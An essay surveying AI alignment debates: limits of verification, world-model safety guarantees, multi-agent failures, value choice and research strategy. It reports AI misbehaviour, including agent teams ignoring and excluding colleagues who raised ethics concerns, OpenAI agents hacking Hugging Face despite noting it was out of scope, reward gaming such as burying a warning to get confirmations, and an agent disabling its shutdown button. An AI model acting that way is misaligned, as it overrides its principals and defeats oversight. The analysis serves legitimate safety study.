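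This part of the argument applies only to a verifier that learns about a system by trying inputs, although under Agarwal's definition the verifier has the system itself. An engineer who opens the system and reads "threshold = 0.04" doesn't need any tests. A proof can also cover infinitely many inputs at once, as when a programmer proves that a sorting program works on every list. The three-way conflict still follows from NP-hardness, but that result is about the worst case.

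Agarwal also ran an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast, sound method certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region, but was inconclusive at 64 per cent and above. This illustrates how a fast method can fail to give an answer, but it is weak evidence of a fundamental barrier. The network was right on only 95 per cent of a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere. The network was also small enough that a slower, exact method could probably have settled the question.

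A developer could accept an incomplete procedure, build each system together with a proof, and refuse to deploy any system without one. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually quick. The theorems leave open whether any highly capable system could have such a proof, so they don't establish that the technical problem is unsolvable. A universal checker is impossible, but a regulator could demand a proof with each system, and developers may be able to supply one.

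### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a proof, or a comparable assurance such as a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

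A hypothetical AI decides once an hour whether to open the gates of a reservoir. The specification is that the water never rises above 10 metres. In the world model, rain adds at most 5 centimetres an hour and open gates remove 8. An override opens the gates for the hour whenever the level starts above 9.9 metres. If the water is below 9.9 metres at first, it can never pass 9.95, because an hour that starts at 9.9 or lower adds at most 5 centimetres and an hour that starts higher ends at least 3 centimetres lower. The proof covers every sequence of showers the world model allows, and it holds even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands.

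If a storm adds 20 centimetres in an hour, the reservoir can overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that, where feasible, the model should allow for more than designers expect. The override would still pass if the model allowed for rain adding 7 centimetres an hour. If it allowed for 9 centimetres, no override could pass because the gates couldn't keep up, so a very cautious model may make certification impossible.

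The model only has to include what matters for the specification, so the reservoir's model can leave out local politics. A general-purpose assistant's model can't, because people act on what the assistant tells them. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. This may be harmless given what is known now, but the same work could help someone do harm if a new pathogen turns out to rely on similar binding, so the model would have to include facts that nobody has discovered yet.

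*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on AI systems that plan with world models and concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that they are safe. Errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. A system that is usually accurate may also be wrong when accuracy matters most, like a rain forecast that is right on 999 days out of 1,000 but wrong on the day of a storm.

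Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, don't ask for a proof. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they write that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the real world works. They give the example of a computer chip on which, according to the circuit diagram, no program can alter a certain memory cell. An attacker can alter it anyway by rapidly changing the cells on either side.

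They approve of society taking justified risks and say that a small remaining danger does not worry them. They compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, where the quality of the seatbelts is irrelevant. Their view depends on a judgement that researchers are very far from being able to build a friendly superintelligence, so the impossibility theorems do little to support or undermine it.

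### One failure in a million

People who give up on certainty still have to decide how often a system may fail. A system that fails once per million actions and takes 100 million actions a day will fail 100 times a day. If each failure is a mistaken refund of £50, the company loses £5,000 a day and can carry on. If a failure could be irreversible, the chance of even one is what matters. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe. At 100 million actions a day, the risk is about 3.6 per cent a year, and a catastrophe within twenty years is slightly more likely than not. This assumes that the actions are independent and that the risk stays constant.

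Ordinary testing can't establish a rate that low. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million actions, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. For one in a trillion, it takes about three trillion. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that when the range of possible situations is large, a finite sample systematically includes too few of the rare situations with high losses. It recommends concentrating oversight on situations where safety is at stake, which helps when people can identify those situations in advance.

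Failures may also not be independent. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so an input that causes one copy to fail may cause all of them to fail at once. Großmann adds that a system able to replicate itself could spread a single fault widely, and that competition may favour systems that perform better but are less well aligned.

### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Suppose a company keeps an original and a backup of every file, and has two programs that clear out duplicates. One deletes the original whenever it finds a backup, and the other deletes the backup whenever it finds an original. Each program is safe when it runs alone, because it always leaves one copy. But if both check at the same moment, they delete both copies. Engineers can fix this by making the programs take turns, but to prove that the repaired pair is safe, they have to examine the two programs together.

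Composition is harder when agents work for different people. Ann and Ben are looking for jobs in the same town, and each has an AI agent that sends applications. Each agent can either hold back and send a few careful applications or flood employers with thousands. The table shows how well each person does, with Ann's score first.

| | Ben's agent holds back | Ben's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
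| Ann's agent floods | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann does better if her agent floods, whatever Ben's agent does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if Ben's agent doesn't flood, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The same is true for Ben. Both agents therefore flood, employers stop reading applications properly, and Ann and Ben get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have had if neither agent flooded. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents understood their instructions and served their owners loyally, so making them more loyal wouldn't help.

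Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effect on others. It has *social alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarization, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment only.

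Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment generally requires governance, because the operator's interests diverge from everyone else's. In the job-hunting example, a penalty of more than 2 points for flooding would make holding back the better choice whatever the other agent did. A technical solution could be to let the agents make binding promises to each other, so that each could promise to hold back if the other did too.

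Cooperation between agents isn't always good for everyone else. If the two agents were setting prices for rival shops, a payoff of 3 each might be cartel profits. Korinek and Balwit point out that societies let companies take business from each other because customers benefit, so a company's AI can be socially aligned while imposing large losses on its competitors. Which losses are acceptable is partly a question of values.

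### Organizations of AI agents

Ann's and Ben's agents serve different people. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that share a goal. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, both as a single agent and as an "AI Organization", a team of agents running on the same model with different roles.

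In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy advising a client on how to increase profits or cut costs. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank that had grown through discriminatory lending. Agents with roles such as research director and web search intern emailed each other and produced a proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion between them. An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, basing the ethics score on Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow.

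The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and fake stories tended to attract more views. The other chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Here the researchers could run the programs and count the fake stories and missed cases.

On average the organizations did better at business and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, partly because they refused more often and a refusal counted as ethical. With refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points. The researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. Because the raters were crowdworkers,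 this supports the grader's scores as a measure of ordinary moral judgement, not of expert opinion.

The transcripts suggest reasons for the gap. A single agent saw the whole problem, while an agent working only on financial projections usually considered only the finances. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and then left those agents off later emails. Reviewing each other's work didn't reliably help. In one run, an agent that had designed a fairly balanced news-ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation. Changing the size and structure of the consultancy didn't change the gap much.

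A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much better on some tasks. The table shows how far the organization's ethics score fell below the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Opus 4.5 behaved better on news recommendation both alone and in a team, and the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for sending emails.

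This is good evidence that safety tests on one agent can miss problems that appear in a team. It doesn't show that a team of perfectly aligned agents would misbehave, since the individual agents were not perfectly aligned and the researchers designed the tasks to set profit against ethics. The researchers conclude that aligned agents don't form an aligned team "by default". The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that better training of individual models can close the gap between single agents and teams, though not reliably.

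A 2026 incident raises a similar worry. Agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one agent's note that the attack was outside its intended scope but should continue: "task impossible, peers doing it". The other agents' behaviour may have influenced this one, but the remark doesn't show that it would have stopped had it been alone.

### Is safety a task without end?

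Großmann concludes that nobody can solve alignment once and for all. Even if a model is aligned, developers have to establish alignment again for a group of models, and then again for a society that includes them. He describes a system that sends police where they have recorded the most crime. Officers record more crime in the places they patrol, so the system sends even more officers there. This feedback can escalate even if every record is accurate. Großmann would invest in making institutions more resilient, monitoring the effects of AI after deployment, and holding the people who deploy it responsible.

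In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), Casper reaches a similar view from the history of nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to, so in Casper's terms the technical problem is virtually solved, but the institutions that control the weapons still put people in danger. Casper argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if AI's wider effects on society caused no catastrophes and the people in charge of it were reliably benevolent and responsible. He expects powerful AI to spread to people who are neither, and would prioritize government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

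Casper also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model, because the same email could be marketing or fraud depending on who sends it and why. They regard AI as a normal technology, whose effects depend on people and institutions.

These arguments show that aligned models would not be enough, but such models could still be necessary. Engineers inspect bridges for as long as people use them, but someone first had to work out how to build a bridge that stands up. The nuclear example supports this too, since governments can control their warheads partly because a warhead doesn't choose its own target. If it did, a well-run ministry of defence could do little to keep it under control.

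Institutions are good at managing harms that happen repeatedly and leave people able to respond. If AI agents flood employers with applications, employers can charge a fee and raise it if it is too low. The necessity claim is about a system that people can no longer correct and that might interfere with the institutions meant to respond. An institution could still prevent the harm by stopping anyone from building such a system, but it couldn't rely on learning from the first failure.

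Großmann considers the objection that alignment is meant to prevent only catastrophes. He replies that this assumes we can identify catastrophic risks in advance, but small changes in a complex society can combine and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. That is a reason to watch for gradual harms as well, but not to think that the same monitoring would work against a superintelligence. Großmann also warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that society needs now. This makes sense if companies keep building AI in the meantime. However, MIRI, which he criticizes for treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all, wants development to stop until alignment is solved, and a halt would also reduce many of the harms he describes.

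Readers of Casper's essay raised some of the same points. One noted that many technical researchers already talk about governance. The same reader compared alignment methods to high-security laboratories for dangerous viruses, which aren't a waste of effort just because some scientists work with viruses in less secure ones. Another reader expected the crucial period to last a few decades at most, because much smarter systems would then change the institutions themselves.

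Casper replied that he was not against alignment research, but thought leading AI companies gave it more attention than its usefulness justified. He thought it more likely than not that researchers were already good enough at alignment for safety. Someone who agrees with him has a strong reason to spend the next pound on institutions. The reader who made the comparison with laboratories expects alignment to become much harder as AI changes, and wants people working on both alignment and institutions.

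## Which values a system should follow, and who decides

The reservoir proof starts from a written requirement that the water stay below 10 metres. A system with wide powers also needs a requirement, but nobody has written one that most people would accept. This is the philosophical part of the diagnosis, because designers who could make a machine pursue any target would still have to choose one.

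### Six candidates

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could follow. They often agree, but it's easy to find a case where they don't.

Suppose Ruth tells her AI shopping assistant to order the same as last week. Last week's list included a cake for a birthday that has passed. It also included grapefruit juice, which interferes with her new heart tablets, though she doesn't know this. The chocolate on the list comes from a firm that uses child labour, which she knows and doesn't mind. She smokes, understands the risks, and walks to the corner shop for cigarettes every week.

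| What the assistant follows | What it orders |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what she says | Everything on the list, including the cake |
| Intentions: what she means | The list without the cake |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour suggests she wants | The same, plus cigarettes |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | The same, but without the juice |
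| Interests: what is good for her | No juice and no cigarettes |
| Values: what the assistant morally ought to do | No juice and a different chocolate, with or without cigarettes |

Gabriel finds problems with every option. An agent that takes instructions literally can miss the point, as one did in the boat-racing game CoastRunners when it circled to collect points and never finished the race. Intentions are better, but people sometimes intend to hurt themselves or others. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Ruth, for example, may walk to the corner shop mainly to talk to the shopkeeper. People who have had hard lives may also have learned to want very little, and an assistant that follows their preferences would keep giving them very little. Informed preferences can still be malicious, since a well-informed person can enjoy seeing a rival fail. It may also be in someone's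 interest to steal.

Developers have relied heavily on users' preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes systems that give users what their clicks suggest they want, although what people click on may not benefit them.

Gabriel prefers the last row, partly because a moral principle can combine the others. For example, an assistant might follow instructions unless they would harm somebody else. But the last row is also the vaguest. People would disagree about whether the assistant should buy the cigarettes, depending on whether they put Ruth's freedom or her health first. A designer who chooses "values" as the target must still decide whose values to use.

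### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious version of informed preferences, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. He explained "volition" with the example of a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, thinking the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. The man has chosen A, but in one sense he wants B. To extrapolate humanity's volition, a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where those wishes cohere, or agree. Yudkowsky wanted the superintelligence to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

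This approach is attractive because designers wouldn't have to know the right values, only describe a way of finding them. But there are many ways to extrapolate a person's wishes, and they may give different results. Someone who reads the arguments against eating meat and then spends ten years on a farm might end up with different views from someone who does these things in the opposite order, and it isn't clear which order is correct. Different people's extrapolated wishes might also have little in common, in which case the system would do little.

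Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on what solving alignment would take, objects to the standard the proposal sets. If a machine is going to take irrevocable control of the future, its makers must foresee every mistake they would later have wanted to correct. Carlsmith doubts that people ever had that much control over the future, or that they needed it for things to go well. In 2022 Yudkowsky described two routes to alignment. One was to build a machine that wants exactly what our extrapolated selves would want, and the other was to build a corrigible machine that doesn't want exactly that. He called both unsolvable, for different reasons.

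### Philosophy at the speed of engineering

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, has argued for years that the philosophical problems deserve more attention. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Wei Dai, 2019) begins with the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. One such question is which beings can suffer. If a civilization runs trillions of digital minds and is wrong about whether they feel anything, that mistake could matter more than everything else it does.

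Dai could think of only a few ways for this to go well. People could answer the questions first and program in the answers. They could instead program in philosophical reasoning, once they understand it as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. An AI could learn to do philosophy from humans. Humanity could stop technological progress at some point and spend thousands of years thinking. Or AI systems could stay under the control of their users, with enough of those users caring about philosophy to get it right eventually. Dai thinks each could easily go wrong, because developers compete and people can be misled.

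A society whose machines enforced its laws perfectly might not be able to correct its mistakes. This matters because one objection is that societies have always managed with bad philosophy. They have, but they could usually correct their mistakes later, as people did when they abolished slavery after centuries.

The worry is greater if AI speeds up technology more than philosophy. One writer compared the result to having the science of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460. One reason to expect this gap is that a developer can reward a model for code that passes its tests or for a proof that a program can check, but there is no such test for an answer about the moral status of animals. Another is that companies have more to gain from automating science than from automating philosophy. In Forethought's 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI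 systems must lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that the lack of verifiable answers is the biggest part of the challenge, but still thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy. Great scientists are rarely great philosophers, but this may be because each skill takes people years to learn, and an AI can learn a second skill much more easily. Recognizing success is a harder problem. Another interview from Forethought considers whether we could tell if an AI were better than us at philosophy, and warns that rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre. For example, eighteenth-century slave owners grading an AI's moral reasoning would have marked it down for condemning slavery.

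In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to deploy a system until it is solved. They may deploy a system despite an illegible problem because they don't notice it. Dai concludes that work on legible problems can have little value or even do harm, because solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

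If this is right, it counts against a simple version of the priority claim, since some technical work would make things worse. It also makes explaining a problem to the people in charge as important as solving it. Wei Dai has urged philosophers to explain the problems because he thinks that trying to solve them directly is very hard and probably not the best use of their time. But the argument assumes that leaders hold back when they understand a danger, and the managers in Yudkowsky's story understood the danger and carried on. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of such problems, Dai admits feeling somewhat hopeless about making all of them clear to the right people.

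### Adding up what people want

Even if each person's values were clear, a system that serves many people would have to combine them. Suppose Ruth's three children have to decide whether her assistant should buy cigarettes without comment, buy them with a warning, or refuse.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Buy | Warn | Refuse |
| Dan | Warn | Refuse | Buy |
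| Zoe | Refuse | Buy | Warn |

Zoe would like the assistant to refuse, but if it won't, she'd rather it buy without a warning. Each of these rankings makes sense. But Amy and Zoe prefer buying to warning, Amy and Dan prefer warning to refusing, and Dan and Zoe prefer refusing to buying. So whatever the assistant does, two of the three children would prefer the same alternative.

The order of voting then decides the result, so whoever sets the order can get the outcome they want. If the children first choose between buying and warning, buying wins and then loses to refusing. If they start with warning and refusing, warning wins and then loses to buying.

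The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved a more general result. With three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting three mild conditions. The group must prefer one option to another if everyone does, its ranking of two options must not depend on how people rank a third, and no one person's preferences may always decide the group's ranking.

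Arrow's theorem may be less of an obstacle for machines than it appears. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) points out that the theorem depends on constraints that may not apply to AI, such as having no way to compare different people's preferences. If the assistant could tell that Dan and Amy would be nearly happy with a warning, while Zoe would be only mildly annoyed, it could choose the warning.

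Eckersley is more troubled by theorems in which moral principles conflict, because that conflict can arise within one person's thinking. The following example measures welfare on a scale where any value above 0 means a life worth living.

| World | People | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100 each |
| 2 | The same 1 million, and another 1 billion | 101 each, and 1 each |
| 3 | 1.001 billion | 2 each |

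World 2 seems at least as good as World 1, because everyone from World 1 is better off in it and the extra people have lives worth living. World 3 seems better than World 2, because its people are equal and have higher welfare both in total and on average. But World 1 seems better than World 3, where a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. No consistent ranking can include all three judgements.

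Letting a machine learn its values from people instead of writing them down doesn't help. As Eckersley notes, the people who train it share these intuitions, so if the machine ends up with a complete ranking of outcomes, that ranking will still violate at least one of the intuitions. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, in which rival moral theories have something like votes, in proportion to how plausible they are. Eckersley objects that schemes of this kind need an exchange rate between the theories and still don't escape the impossibility results.

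He thinks the machine should be unsure. In one version, it leaves some pairs of worlds unranked, like the gaps in preferences that Thornley uses for shutdown. But it must leave at least two of the three comparisons above open. If it ranks World 2 at least as high as World 1, and World 3 above World 2, for example, it must also rank World 3 above World 1.

In the other version, the machine gives each possible ranking a probability. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the three judgements, so the chances of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/3. For a cycle of *n* judgements, the largest is at least 1/*n*. An uncertain machine could act when one option is clearly more likely to be best and otherwise ask for human guidance. Eckersley lists other possibilities, including doing nothing and choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal.

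The theorems leave many decisions unaffected, such as whether to cure a disease cheaply, because these don't involve a cycle. But no amount of research can produce a target that satisfies all of the conflicting intuitions. Someone has to decide which intuition to give up, or how to act while the question is open.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. He doesn't prove either claim, and the second looks doubtful because an agent that can't decide which of the three worlds is best may still be sure that it needs more electricity to bring about any of them.

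### Can the choice wait?

Perhaps nobody has to settle any of this before building advanced AI. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined alignment narrowly: a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. He deliberately excluded the problem of working out what is right. An aligned assistant that was unsure what its operator wanted would ask her when the question seemed important enough to interrupt her. On this view, people could first build machines that try to help, and then use them to think about ethics.

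Carlsmith instead says that people *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and *handle* it if they build such agents without a bad takeover, which might mean locking the system in a box and never using it. They *solve* it only if they also get the main benefits of superintelligence, with a significant part of those benefits coming from the agents. None of this requires the machine to share human values, and Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to aim for a system that we would trust with unlimited power.

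Under these definitions, the necessity claim depends much less on philosophy, because a machine that someone can direct and correct doesn't need a final theory of ethics. In the discussion of Christiano's definition, Dai objected that it moves crucial problems out of "alignment" and makes them seem less urgent. A machine that is trying to help could still give people too much power too quickly, or offer them moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't decide priorities, but he still wanted to keep the problems separate.

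Another participant suggested that a well-motivated machine could help us understand our values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai asked how it would know which actions those were. Suppose it cuts down an old forest and plants a new one. Someone who cares about timber would say it has reversed the damage, but someone who loved the old trees would disagree. The machine needs some idea of what matters before it can tell which actions are irreversible.

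Gabriel suggests that engineers who build a system before deciding which values it should follow may rule out some values by their choice of method. This would undermine what he calls the *simple thesis*, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people like later. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trying to maximize a total reward, which suits moral theories in which people should maximize something, such as happiness. It may be much harder to make such a system respect rights, which forbid some acts even when they would increase the total.

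Some of the choices have to be made now anyway. Eckersley gives the example of software that helps a health service allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests. It has to trade off length of life against quality of life, whether or not anyone has thought about how it should.

Suppose, though, that these difficulties are manageable, and a company builds a superintelligent assistant that does exactly what its chief executive wants, without anyone having to solve ethics. The chief executive then asks it to make his control of the company and the country permanent. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned assistant would try to help. If it succeeded, he alone would have permanently decided which values to follow.

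Engineers could build the assistant to refuse such requests. That would be a good idea, but it is itself a choice of values, and somebody would have to make sure other developers did the same. If several people had equally powerful assistants, they might keep each other in check without any law. The weakness of this arrangement is clear from the job-hunting agents in the last section, which served their owners loyally and left both worse off. Postponement therefore seems to need institutions that can restrain whoever gives the machine its orders. Such institutions are also dangerous, because any body with enough power to keep everyone's options open may use it to take those options away.

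### Who has the right to choose?

Gabriel argues that even if a philosopher found the true moral theory, this wouldn't settle what AI should do, because the philosopher probably couldn't persuade everyone else. Reasonable people would still disagree, and a machine built to follow the theory would impose it on those who rejected it. He therefore thinks the main task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) similarly notes that deciding what is appropriate for everyone is partly a political task, although research has tended to focus on a single operator.

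Gabriel considers three ways to do this. One is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. Most people agree that nobody should be tortured, whether they believe that life is sacred or want less suffering. But such rights mostly rule things out and give a system little guidance on what to pursue. Rights to food, housing and health care would give more guidance, but have less support. Agreement can also be thin. A survey of 84 AI ethics documents found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these meant. Companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

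In the second method, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. If Ruth's children didn't know which of them would be old, or would smoke, they might well agree on a warning. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe, might want to keep opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI benefit the world's poorest. The third method combines people's views directly, by adding up preferences or through voting and public discussion. Arrow's theorem limits adding up preferences, and voting can produce the same cycles.

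This is a good case for treating the choice as one of legitimacy, which research can't supply. A proof that a policy is right doesn't give its author the authority to impose it. But research is still needed on what makes a process fair and who should take part, which are philosophical questions. Animals and people who haven't been born can't vote, and Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of people alive today may give them too much power over the future. A fair process can also choose something terrible, which is why Gabriel would limit what each society's majority can decide.

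LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and calls alignment fundamentally a problem of governance. He borrows the economic concepts of a principal, who delegates a job, and an agent, who does it. Misalignment can arise because the agent's measured objective is a poor substitute for the real one, because the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or because several principals want different things. LaCroix expects misalignment to get worse as systems become more general and affect more people, though he presents this as a hypothesis. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, which had a narrow task in which few people had conflicting stakes.

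LaCroix concludes that institutions must keep asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it. This seems right for systems with many users. He also claims that for complex goals it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is, since a reliable measure could be used to write a better objective. This claim is less convincing, because a bilingual reader can tell that a translation is bad without being able to write a formula for good ones, and regulators could catch many failures in the same way.

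### Making the choice hold

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose that a system may count as aligned if people agree on the procedure for setting its aims. LaCroix replies that such agreement can reduce conflict between principals but doesn't fix a bad measure or let anyone see inside the machine. Solving those problems may require auditors and disclosure laws, but it also requires people who know how to build and inspect AI.

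Suppose Ruth's children agree that the assistant should buy her cigarettes but warn her. To train it, the developer rewards it when Ruth confirms that she has seen the warning. It learns to put the warning in a long message that she confirms without reading. The children's decision was fair, and the developer tried to carry it out, but the assistant follows a different rule. They could probably have relied on a human shopper's common sense. Having more people vote would not solve this problem, because it would not help an engineer translate "warn" into a reward.

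A legitimate process must also allow people to revise their decisions. The children may learn something new and vote again next year, and citizens expect to be able to change their laws too. The assistant then has to accept the new rule. If it is still pursuing the old one, it has the same reason to resist the change that the database agent had for disabling its shutdown button. Even the fairest process for choosing values therefore requires corrigibility, which researchers still don't know how to guarantee.

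## What experiments show about technical progress

Researchers might learn to guarantee corrigibility by proving theorems, or by training real models and fixing what goes wrong. If the problem is mathematical, progress may depend on a few gifted people and a lot of time, and a thousand extra engineers might not help. Engineers, computers and other AI systems can all contribute if the problem is experimental, but only if researchers can see the failures and survive them.

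### The case for a theory first

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, has argued that safety needs a theory in advance. A superintelligence can outsmart people, so nobody can list its future actions and check each one. Its builders would have to know that it won't attempt anything harmful, even though they can't know what it will do. Kosoy doubts that anything except mathematics could give them that knowledge.

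Experience sometimes gives people knowledge of this kind. A beginner who can't predict a champion chess program's moves can still predict, without a theorem, that it will win, because it has beaten everyone like her before. But her prediction is reliable only because the rules stay the same and the program plays the same way whether or not somebody is keeping score. A superintelligence could have options that no earlier system had, and it could notice when people were testing it.

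Paul Christiano replied to Kosoy that he could imagine a system that was safe without any new theory and intelligent only to the extent that it imitated intelligent people. He admitted that nobody knew how to build one that could compete with the best alternatives. Kosoy answered that such a system would be merely human, and that an AI able to protect people from other, malicious AIs would have to acquire and defend resources, which is the behaviour people fear. Today's language models lend a little support to both views. They first learn to predict human writing, but developers then train them with rewards, and the more they do so, the less they can rely on the models' resemblance to people.

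MIRI tried the theoretical approach for longer than almost anyone. In early 2021 the front page of its website still described its work as "foundational mathematical research". The papers listed there included *Logical Induction*, which is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved, and *Embedded Agency*, which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

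MIRI had concentrated on questions like these since 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a largely confidential programme that involved much more engineering, and in 2020 it said this programme had largely failed. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI still funded some research, but its leaders found none of it promising enough to concentrate on.

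This record is weaker evidence against theory than it looks, because the programme MIRI called a failure was the one that involved more engineering, and MIRI's judgement of the whole field was about the speed of progress. One critic who still favours theory blames MIRI's results partly on poor organization and too little attention to earlier research, and would combine mathematics with experiments designed to test it. But the record is a good reason not to expect a theory soon, since the group most committed to finding one no longer relies on doing so.

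### The case for learning from real models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that alignment is a machine-learning problem. He said almost all progress in training large neural networks had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and he expected the same of alignment. He thought the lack of progress so far was almost no evidence that the problem was unsolvable, because so few people had tried. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people doing other machine-learning research, and said this effort on alignment wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4.

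Developers at the time relied on people to rate a model's answers, and he expected this to fail once the answers became too complex for people to judge. Suppose a future model designs a stronger successor and a method for making it safe, and no human can understand either. The researchers can ask the model whether the method works, but they can't tell whether it is answering honestly.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak assumes that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so lessons from today's models should carry over. He doubts that methods showing no sign of working now will work later. He thinks AI safety, like computer security, will need several imperfect defences rather than a single brilliant insight, and that people will be slow to adopt them. In computer security, for example, researchers knew in 1996 that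 MD5, a way of checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

For the same reason, Barak rejects the plan to build an AI scientist, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He expects companies to deploy powerful agents widely before any AI scientist can solve it.

Barak also compares AI with aviation. Commercial flights now have about one fatal accident in 16 million, but the death rate per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly a hundred, which means it halved every seven and a half years on average. He argues that AI developers don't have 50 years. Aviation also had the advantage that investigators could learn from each crash while the rest of the world carried on.

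### Automating the experiments

The shortage of researchers would matter less if AI systems could do the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models could help to align themselves. In one of the company's experiments, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as political bias in language models with very little human help.

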